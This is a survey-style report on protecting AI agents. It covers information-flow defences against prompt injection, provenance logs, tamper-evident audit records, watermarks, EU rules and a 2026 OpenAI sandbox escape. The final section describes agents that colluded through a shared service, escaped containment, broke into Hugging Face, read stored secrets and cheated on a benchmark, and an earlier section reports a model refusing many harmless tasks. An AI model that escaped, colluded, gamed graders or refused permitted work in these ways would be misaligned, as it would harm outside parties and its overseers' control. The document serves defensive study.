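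The checks also added little security on this test, partly because of the choice of attacks. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 pairs needed a tool that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a money transfer during a request to summarise transactions. A plan written in advance stops nearly all of these without any labels. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels, and a perfect score on them is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.6%.

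Randori's higher completion rate doesn't show that flow tracking leaves task completion unaffected, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planning model can endorse untrusted data in advance. Without endorsement, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another. Garby and colleagues also cite TypeGuard, a separate system that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers concluded that many of those tasks would violate any secure policy, so part of the drop comes from requests that are unsafe to automate.

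*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2026) tested several defences on attacks that are harder to separate from the user's task. It began by running 40 AgentDojo office tasks, each with one attack, on GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the attacks worked even without a defence, so these cases couldn't show whether a defence was effective.

A model then rewrote each case so that the attack was about the same subject as the user's request, changed content without adding an action, and took effect only under a stated condition. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice contains an instruction for the agent to report a total of $50 instead of the real total of $500.

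Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded without a defence. Three (7.5%) succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, and one (2.5%) succeeded against CaMeL. This difference between the two defences could easily be due to chance. But CaMeL completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks (27.5%), while PromptArmor completed 36 (90%), and that difference is almost certainly real. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for this workload, unless one successful attack would do serious harm.

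That advantage might not hold against an attacker who studies the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to revise injections over six rounds, based on which earlier ones had worked. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack, but the revised attacks raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 28.0%. They didn't test PromptArmor, but it also depends on recognising hostile text.

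One study tested ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. A design that reduces task completion less may be possible. ROPE, from a team that overlaps with the study's, allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. It reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any category of task.

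*ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than prompt-based defences and filters, because it writes a program where an ordinary agent would only name a tool.

Randori's two failures in 1,296 runs and CaMeL's one in 40 don't show that Randori is safer, because the two tests used different attacks, models and tasks. Randori faced AgentDojo's fixed attacks, most of which its plan would have stopped anyway, while CaMeL faced attacks designed to work inside a legitimate plan. The completion figures given here also come from different conditions, with no attacks in the banking test runs and attacks in the office test runs.

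### Flow tracking in a command shell

AgentDojo's tools have predictable effects, such as sending an email, but the effects of a shell command are much harder to predict from its text. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that instead monitors what each command does.

Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. The command takes on the labels of everything it has read. Like Sandlock, Flowsh holds any file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. It then applies them if the policy allows it, and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before they leave.

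Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office-style tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. They compared it with four alternatives:

- The lax sandbox allows everything, but asks for approval of any action it can't show to be safe.
- The standard sandbox follows Claude Code's settings.
- The strict sandbox makes files read-only and allows network access only to sites that supply software packages.
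- Simple flow tracking treats the output of every command as untrusted and secret.

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | Office tasks completed with nobody to approve | Successful attacks with nobody to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox with approval prompts | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
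| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple flow tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

A developer who finished ten Terminal-Bench tasks would see about four approval requests with Flowsh and 97 with the lax sandbox. But with Flowsh, the agent fails roughly one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. Some of these failures occur because the prototype stops background programs, such as servers, when a command ends.

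The attack figures are unusually informative because Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model produced once the injected text reached it. GPT-6.2 Sol's own resistance therefore contributed nothing to Flowsh's score of zero. When someone was available to approve actions, the first request they saw was for the attack itself in 39 of 45 attacked runs.

Without an approver, Flowsh's completion rate depended heavily on the data. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. An assistant that reads outside email alongside private files would often handle both, so its completion rate could be far below the 58.8% average. The rate could be higher than average for users who rarely combine the two.

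In simple tests, Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer with Flowsh and used 17–55% more tokens.

### Extending CaMeL to several agents

Larger systems often have a coordinating agent that hands work to specialist agents. If CaMeL runs separately in each agent, it doesn't track untrusted data passed between them. Suppose the coordinator gets a list of job applicants from a database agent, then asks a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. CaMeL treats the database text as untrusted inside the first two agents, but the messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user and trusts the whole request, including the summary. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an instruction hidden in the database reached the messaging agent this way, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outside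 address.

Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. That agent's planning model can read the instructions but not the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it moves between agents.

To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents. They ran 97 tasks without attacks and 949 cases with attacks for each model and design.

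| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
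| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past separate copies of CaMeL used the gap between agents, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. However, older models completed far fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from more than three quarters to a quarter. The drop was smaller for newer models. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

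Without defences, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite resisted far more attacks than GPT-4.1, but it also failed most of its ordinary tasks, so attack success rates are hard to interpret without task completion rates. Defending GPT-5.5 lowered its task completion by about 20 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because no attack succeeded against it even without defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

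Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Someone also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

The drawbacks would probably be greater in a full deployment, because Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's policy checks off throughout, and those checks halved completion in the banking test.

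### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

Randori's two failures in the banking test involved the same task and the same attack. This was the bill-payment case from the previous section, where an attacker had replaced the file that the user told the agent to follow. The labels worked correctly, but the agent had already endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks the fraudulent payment but would also block a legitimate one.

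Garby and colleagues argue that this is a limit on what information-flow control can do, because the attack lies in what the file means. Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but an order to follow if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. It gets the same label in both cases because its words and source are the same.

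Garby and colleagues' further evidence, that four independent systems were left with the same few failures, is weaker than it sounds. Only Randori and CaMeL failed on the payment task. The reported overlap with TACIT and FIDES concerns the hotel review, where the scoring was at fault. All four systems were also tested on AgentDojo's tasks, so some agreement is unsurprising. The argument from meaning is stronger because it doesn't depend on any benchmark.

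A more detailed record of who wrote the file would help in some cases. Conflux, described in the previous section, would reject a payment if a stranger who wasn't allowed to make it had edited the file. But an outside supplier isn't allowed to spend the user's money either, so the same rule would reject a genuine invoice. A developer can narrow the exception instead, for example by letting the file supply the amount but requiring the recipient to come from the user's saved contacts. That limits the damage from a false invoice, though the agent could still pay the wrong amount.

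People often leave decisions like this to a model. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. Some requests gave every detail, some left details such as the amount to a document, and some left the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

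Progent and DRIFT, two defences that restrict an agent's tools according to the user's request, kept attack success low even on open-ended tasks. They often did so by allowing only tools that read data. That protects the user but also stops the agent from completing many tasks, such as those on a to-do list it has been asked to work through.

### What the benchmarks leave out

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test in which an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks well. Attacks that the agency's AI centre, CAISI, developed for that particular model succeeded far more often. The model is old, but AutoDojo's results suggest that filters are still vulnerable to attacks adapted to them.

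Rewording an injection shouldn't defeat a correct information-flow policy, so a capable attacker would probably look for mistakes in the policy or the tracking software instead. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter missed some influences that ran through branches the program didn't take. Software with this flaw can still get a perfect score on a benchmark that doesn't test those branches. LLMbda's proof rules out the flaw in its own interpreter, but multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw.

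**Long-running work.** AgentDojo originally gave the agent one task at a time and reset it before each one. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that, without these resets, an injection might take effect during a later task that uses the tools the attack requires. Persistent memory creates a related problem, because text saved from an untrusted page may be retrieved weeks later and look like the agent's own trusted notes. Flowsh reduces this risk for files by storing each file's label with the file.

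Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks for pairs of attack properties, such as an attack that is both hidden from the user and aimed at the agent's memory. Of 144 possible pairs, 19 didn't appear in any benchmark. Most of the missing pairs involved the less common properties, so adding more cases of the usual kind wouldn't cover them.

**Writing the policies.** Someone has to decide what each tool may accept before a benchmark run starts. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out partly because any choice would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Some ordinary workplace rules are also hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires an open incident ticket at every step and a resolution or escalation before the agent finishes. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to require a later action.

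Flowsh's results with user approval come from tests with a simulated user who refused every action influenced by an attack and approved everything else. Reducing the number of requests won't be enough to make real users this accurate, because Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Flowsh can also show users what a command would change and where its data would go, but Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this improves users' decisions.

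## What can records of a model's actions and outputs show?

CaMeL's interpreter can block an email when it finds that the recipient's address came from notes that outsiders can edit. If an email has already been sent, a record of where the address came from can help an investigator work out which document contained it, which model extracted it, and what else the agent did with that document.

A label such as "untrusted" is enough to decide quickly whether to block an action, but an investigator reconstructing what happened needs the separate steps in order, including the ones that looked harmless at the time. Nobody has to write a policy before keeping records, but logging an action, such as sending an email, doesn't block it.

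### Entities, activities and agents

Much of the work on such records builds on W3C PROV, a format that the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, published in 2013. It describes past events using three kinds of item. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as running a program. An agent is the person, organisation or software responsible for an activity. Named links connect each item to what came before it. For example, a file "was generated by" an activity, and that activity "used" another file.

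PROV is older than language-model agents and has no standard way to describe a prompt. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add classes for AI agents, prompts, models, model runs, responses and tool runs. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and save the summary as a file. A small record in this style might look like this:

| Item | Kind in PROV | Class in PROV-AGENT | Links to other items |
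|---|---|---|---|
| `assistant` | Agent | AIAgent | |
| `report.txt` | Entity | DomainData | |
| `prompt-1` | Entity | Prompt | was derived from `report.txt` |
| `model-run-1` | Activity | AIModelInvocation | used `prompt-1` |
| `response-1` | Entity | ResponseData | was generated by `model-run-1`; was attributed to `assistant` |
| `write-file-1` | Activity | AgentTool | was informed by `model-run-1`; was associated with `assistant` |
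| `summary.txt` | Entity | DomainData | was generated by `write-file-1`; was attributed to `assistant` |

Here `response-1` contains the model's tool call, and `write-file-1` is the workflow carrying it out. A full record would also include the model's name, provider and settings.

If the summary gives the wrong delivery date, someone can follow the links back from `summary.txt`. If the prompt has the right date but the response has the wrong one, the model introduced the mistake. If the prompt is already wrong, they can check the report next. They can also follow the links forward to find later work that relied on the summary.

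The "used" link means that the model received the text, not that the text affected the response. If a prompt contains ten documents, the record links the response to all ten, so an investigator can't tell from the links which ones affected it. Even if the response includes the model's explanation of its choice, that explanation may not give the real cause.

### Where researchers have tested these records

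Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, open-source software for recording scientific workflows. They tested it on an agent that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory are developing to help control a metal 3D printer. A physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, another program scores the options, and the agent, which runs on GPT-4o, picks one. Each choice affects the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later choices.

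The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that mimics the real one. They describe five questions that the records can answer:

- Which data, back to the original sensor readings, led to a given decision?
- What options and scores did the agent have for layer 2, and what reasons did it give for its choice?
- What were the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
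- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did bad data come from, and which results did it affect?

This shows that the links are enough to answer these questions. Souza and colleagues didn't measure how often people find the right cause this way, or whether they find it faster than with ordinary logs.

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, longer trial of Flowcept at the same laboratory. For 40 days, cameras photographed 360 pennycress plants growing in soil with different amounts of nickel. The Frontier supercomputer measured the plants in the images, and biologists asked an agent questions about the results. Flowcept recorded the conversations, the agent's decisions, the code it wrote and the jobs it ran on the supercomputer.

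A biologist could ask for a "provenance card" summarising how the system reached a result. The example card in Rosendo and colleagues' paper covers 24 tasks. It lists the exact version of the image model and when it was trained, the formula for ranking the plants, the highest- and lowest-ranked plants, and the machines used. Someone who doubts the ranking can therefore check whether the agent ranked the plants by height when the question was about leaf area.

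The agent can also use the card to check its own written reports against what ran. Rosendo and colleagues warn that this doesn't replace expert review, because a model checking its own output has blind spots. One of their sample exchanges supports the warning: a biologist asks for the phenotypes (observable traits) of the best plants in the last run, and the agent answers "BESC-856", which looks like the name of a plant line. Either the record or the agent reading it seems to have used the wrong term.

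Recording added less than 1% to the running time, and questions about the records took 3 to 10 seconds to answer. The steps in this workflow were long (the model took about ten seconds per image), so recording could add a larger percentage to the running time of a workflow with thousands of very short steps.

Recording every action is harder than recording quickly. Flowcept records only the Python functions that a developer has marked and the model calls that go through its wrapper. If a function is unmarked, a reader can't tell its missing entry from an action that never happened. Complete mediation therefore matters for records as much as for blocking. In the plant experiment, every model call went through a single gateway, so the record of prompts and responses didn't depend on each programmer remembering to add it.

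Investigators may also need to know who allowed an action. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that companies and universities share for AI experiments. It stores approval decisions and audit logs as evidence that later projects can reuse. Tracing a request through the platform's separate services was only planned, so the prototype shows who approved an experiment better than it shows everything that happened in it.

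### Making changes to a log detectable

Anyone who controls the machine that stores a log can rewrite it, including an agent that has taken over the machine. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length value. Even a tiny change to the data changes the value, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

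Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use this version:

```
mᵢ = H(entryᵢ)
cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)
```

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins data end to end. The software hashes each entry to get *m*, then hashes *m* together with the entry's number and the previous link in the chain, so the last link depends on all the entries and their order.

Suppose an agent reads a contract, emails it to a stranger and then checks a calendar. Someone later edits the second log entry so that the email appears to have gone to Maria. This changes *m*₂, which changes *c*₂ and then *c*₃. An auditor who has the original *c*₃ can recompute the chain and see that the result doesn't match. Deleting the entry or reordering the entries would also change *c*₃.

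The auditor needs a reliable copy of *c*₃ because, as Duddu and colleagues note, anyone can produce a consistent chain for a forged log. Without that copy, the person who edited the log could recompute the whole chain, or cut the log off after the first entry and present *c*₁ as the end. The last link therefore has to be stored where the editor can't change it, or carry a signature the editor can't forge. Even then, the chain only protects entries after the software has written them, so it can't be used to detect an entry that was false from the start.

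Attestation can supply the signature. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. When a program starts there, the processor hashes its code. The processor can then sign a statement containing that hash and a small piece of data from the program, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the data is the last link of the log's hash chain, the signature ties the log to that particular software.

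The software can similarly tie the log to a particular model by hashing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and including the hash. An auditor can then detect whether a company tested one model and presented the results as another's.

### KNOX

KNOX combines these methods for use in regulatory sandboxes, which the EU AI Act requires member states to set up. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems before release. The term doesn't imply any particular isolation software. Regulators want evidence they can trust, but companies don't want to hand over their model weights.

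KNOX runs everything inside trusted execution environments on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. It uses one model as a planner and another as an executor:

1. The planner reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. KNOX adds the system calls and folders those tools need, the laws that apply and any limits such as a timeout. It then signs the resulting policy.
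2. The executor proposes tool calls one at a time. A reference monitor allows a call only if the tool, its arguments and its position all match the list exactly.
3. If a call would disclose personal data, a judge model decides whether that would comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health records.
4. The monitor adds the call, its decision and any result to the record.
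5. When the run ends, the processor signs one statement covering the whole record.

A regulator can check the signature, recompute the chain, confirm which models ran and compare each allowed call with the policy. Several regulators can do this separately without trusting the company or each other.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three fairly small open-weight models as executors and 333 simulated tools. As expected, the monitor blocked every tool call that wasn't in the plan, because it checks for an exact match. But the plan must contain every argument in advance. The earlier request to send Bob a document would fail even without an attack, because the agent had to read the meeting notes to find his address. The simulated tools returned placeholder answers, so the tests don't show how many real tasks would fail this way.

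Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness and suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold. That share would include harmless changes of plan as well as attacks, so a regulator would still have to check which actions KNOX had blocked.

The legal check was less reliable because it depends on a model's judgement:

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
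|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures got through. The record of each one would carry a valid signature, which proves that the judge approved the disclosure but doesn't make it lawful.

A further test used 100 unauthorised system calls. The monitor alone stopped 74. It blocked all the calls sent to it as requests, but only 48% of those made by a tool that was already running. Operating-system restrictions of the kind Sandlock uses stopped the rest. Duddu and colleagues write that KNOX records every allowed or blocked system call, but also that the monitor can't detect what happens inside a running tool. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The signed statement also doesn't directly show that the restrictions were switched on, a gap the researchers leave for future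 work.

Recording and signing took 18 to 53 milliseconds in runs that lasted seconds or minutes, adding less than 1% to the running time in every test. This figure excludes the one-time hashing of the weights and the overhead of running the models inside trusted hardware, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks. It also seems to exclude the judge model's running time.

KNOX's guarantees hold only if Intel and NVIDIA have built their hardware correctly and nobody attacks it physically. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from similar hardware by tampering with its memory connections, and Duddu and colleagues say KNOX depends on manufacturers fixing this. Assuming that nobody will attack the hardware is awkward for a regulator, because the company under inspection would often own the machine and could tamper with it.

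KNOX discards a run and its evidence if the process crashes or the operator pauses it. A company could therefore stop runs that were going badly and submit only the good ones, unless the regulator also required it to account for every run it started.

### Marks on generated content

Workflow records usually stay with whoever ran the agent, so someone who receives an image or an article needs information that travels with it. Signed manifests and watermarks are the main ways to provide this.

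The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed manifest to a file. The manifest contains statements about how the file was made, such as "a generative model produced this image", and a hash of the content. The signature identifies the company or device that signed those statements, and the hash can be used to check whether the content has changed since. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own entry, so the file carries a short record of how it was made and edited.

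Many websites remove this history when people upload files, and a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't include it. If someone edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches the file.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In one common method for text, software uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary in half before each token, then makes the model more likely to choose from one half. Unmarked text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. The chance that at least 130 of 200 tokens in unmarked text come from the favoured half is less than 1 in 50,000. For at least 13 of 20 tokens, the same proportion, the chance is about 13%, so a watermark can't be detected reliably in a short message.

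This kind of watermark survives copying and pasting because it is encoded in the choice of words. Paraphrasing, translation or heavy editing can remove it. It is also weak in text that leaves little choice of wording, such as a list of dates. Detecting it means that a generator using that key probably produced the text, but usually doesn't show who asked for the text or when. Image watermarks change the pixels slightly and can survive some compression and cropping, but enough editing will destroy them too.

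A missing mark proves little, since someone may have removed it or used a model that never adds one. A mark that is present shows where something came from, but not whether it is true. For example, a news agency can sign a real photograph and still give it a false caption. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) distinguishes a message's content from its context, meaning who sent it and why, where, when and how. Its older examples of marks that give context include the seals that people rolled into clay tablets and the watermarks that papermakers have used since the 13th century.

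Marks also don't restrict the model. An agent tricked into emailing a contract to a stranger can still send it with its watermark intact. Marks help recipients, who can label the content, filter it or treat it with more care.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act contains duties to keep logs and to mark generated content. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which covers logging, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The purposes of these logs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, include identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitoring it once it is in use. These provisions don't mention hash chains or attestation, so a system might meet them with a log that its operator can edit without detection.

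The logging duty doesn't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, it begins on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain systems for law enforcement or border control. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it begins on 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same dates. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only summarises office reports probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

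The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance. This power applies mainly to companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and to very large online platforms and search engines.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-generated. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

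The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

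Much of what an agent produces is exempt from marking, including source code and output that only other machines will process, so most tool calls would need no mark. An email to Maria is different because a person will read it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that agents likely to deal with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

Deepfakes need a label that people can notice without special tools, in addition to machine-readable marks. Whoever uses an AI system professionally to make the deepfake must add this label. The same requirement applies to AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control.

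### When a complete log still isn't enough

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, even a complete record would have shown only steps that followed the employee's instructions. KNOX might not have flagged the upload of the credentials, because its planner would have read the pasted prompt as the user's request and could have listed the upload as an expected call. To recognize the attack, an investigator would have to know that the destination belonged to an outsider. But once someone suspects a problem, the record shows which credentials leaked, so the company can cancel them.

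A log can help prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. An agent can send an email in a second, and reading the record a week later can only help repair the damage. OpenAI's delays in detecting some of its agents' actions, covered in the next section, show why timely review matters. Software can monitor a log continuously and stop the agent when something looks wrong, but it has to identify harmful actions and will make mistakes, much as the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode do.

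Detailed logs also create a new collection of private data. Flowcept stores prompts and responses, and KNOX records what the executor read from its tools. If a hospital's agent handles a patient's test results, those results may end up in the log. KNOX hides the company's model weights from regulators, but regulators need the contents of the log entries to recompute the hashes, so they may receive the patient's data.

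The operator can limit this by sharing only the hashes and keeping the contents in a separate store with tighter access. The operator can then delete a patient's data without breaking the chain. After the deletion, an auditor can still confirm that an entry existed and where it came in the sequence, but can no longer see what the agent read.

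## What did the containment failures of 2026 reveal?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of the company's isolated test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and the accompanying technical report is detailed enough to show how each layer of the defence performed.

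### A shared service inside the sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find software flaws and use them to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the attempts in separate containers with no direct internet access, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate.

The containers still needed software packages, the ready-made code that most programs rely on. OpenAI didn't want them downloading packages from public sites, so it used a commercial product called Artifactory to host a package service inside its research network. The service fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the containers.

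The isolation therefore depended on agents using the service only to get packages, and on the service using its internet connection only to fetch them. Both assumptions failed in May, during training. An agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given the runs a shared credential that let them store files there. To reach the internet through the service, agents had to exploit a flaw in it, which they had done by 26 May.

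The research model behind most of July's activity was trained while this message board existed. OpenAI later found that agents had probed the surrounding infrastructure more and more often during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Some of that probing had earned rewards, which made further probing more likely.

### What the agents reached

On 8 July, agents taking ExploitGym got online through the package service again, using a different flaw from the ones OpenAI had just fixed. They guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. They found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the public internet, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

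Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used someone's account on another service to store stolen credentials. Agents running on an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, but agents running on Sol also took part. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

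According to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents took about 17,600 actions before the company cut off their access on 13 July.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

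An agent that can't solve its task has more reason to look for help and spends longer looking. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and some agents were allowed far more than any OpenAI product provides.

Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. Most had obtained it by cheating, and they believed from reading the benchmark's public code that the grader would also check how they had found it. They were trying to satisfy this check, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the extra attacks didn't improve their scores.

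OpenAI is now training its models with rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping, which should make such searches less common. But a test of the limits of a model's ability will always include some tasks the model can't do, so the sandbox has to contain an agent even when it gets stuck.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this well before July.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
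|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential from new runs; tests resumed on 7 July |
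| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's access roles | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly the next day |

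Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" fits the June alert better, since the responders had already identified the test and the message board. But OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the crash a week later didn't know about the board. They treated the crash as a break-in to one piece of software and fixed the flaws they had found. The test runs could still use the rebuilt service, which was still connected to the internet, and agents were back online within about a day of the tests resuming.

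On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not their earlier attack on Hugging Face, which had shut them out six days before. OpenAI would probably have learned of its role in the attack anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence.

During the five-and-a-half-hour delay after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

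### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, as is common in tests of hacking ability. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, and Codex's Auto-review. It also hadn't extended its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, to these tests.

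After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds ChatGPT. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and in one place attributes the result to Codex's software rather than ChatGPT's. Such changes to the prompt and software may make attacks less likely, but they do not block them.

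OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation when it already knew about the incident. The June alert is another reason for caution, because people received that warning and the test continued.

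### Where the design failed

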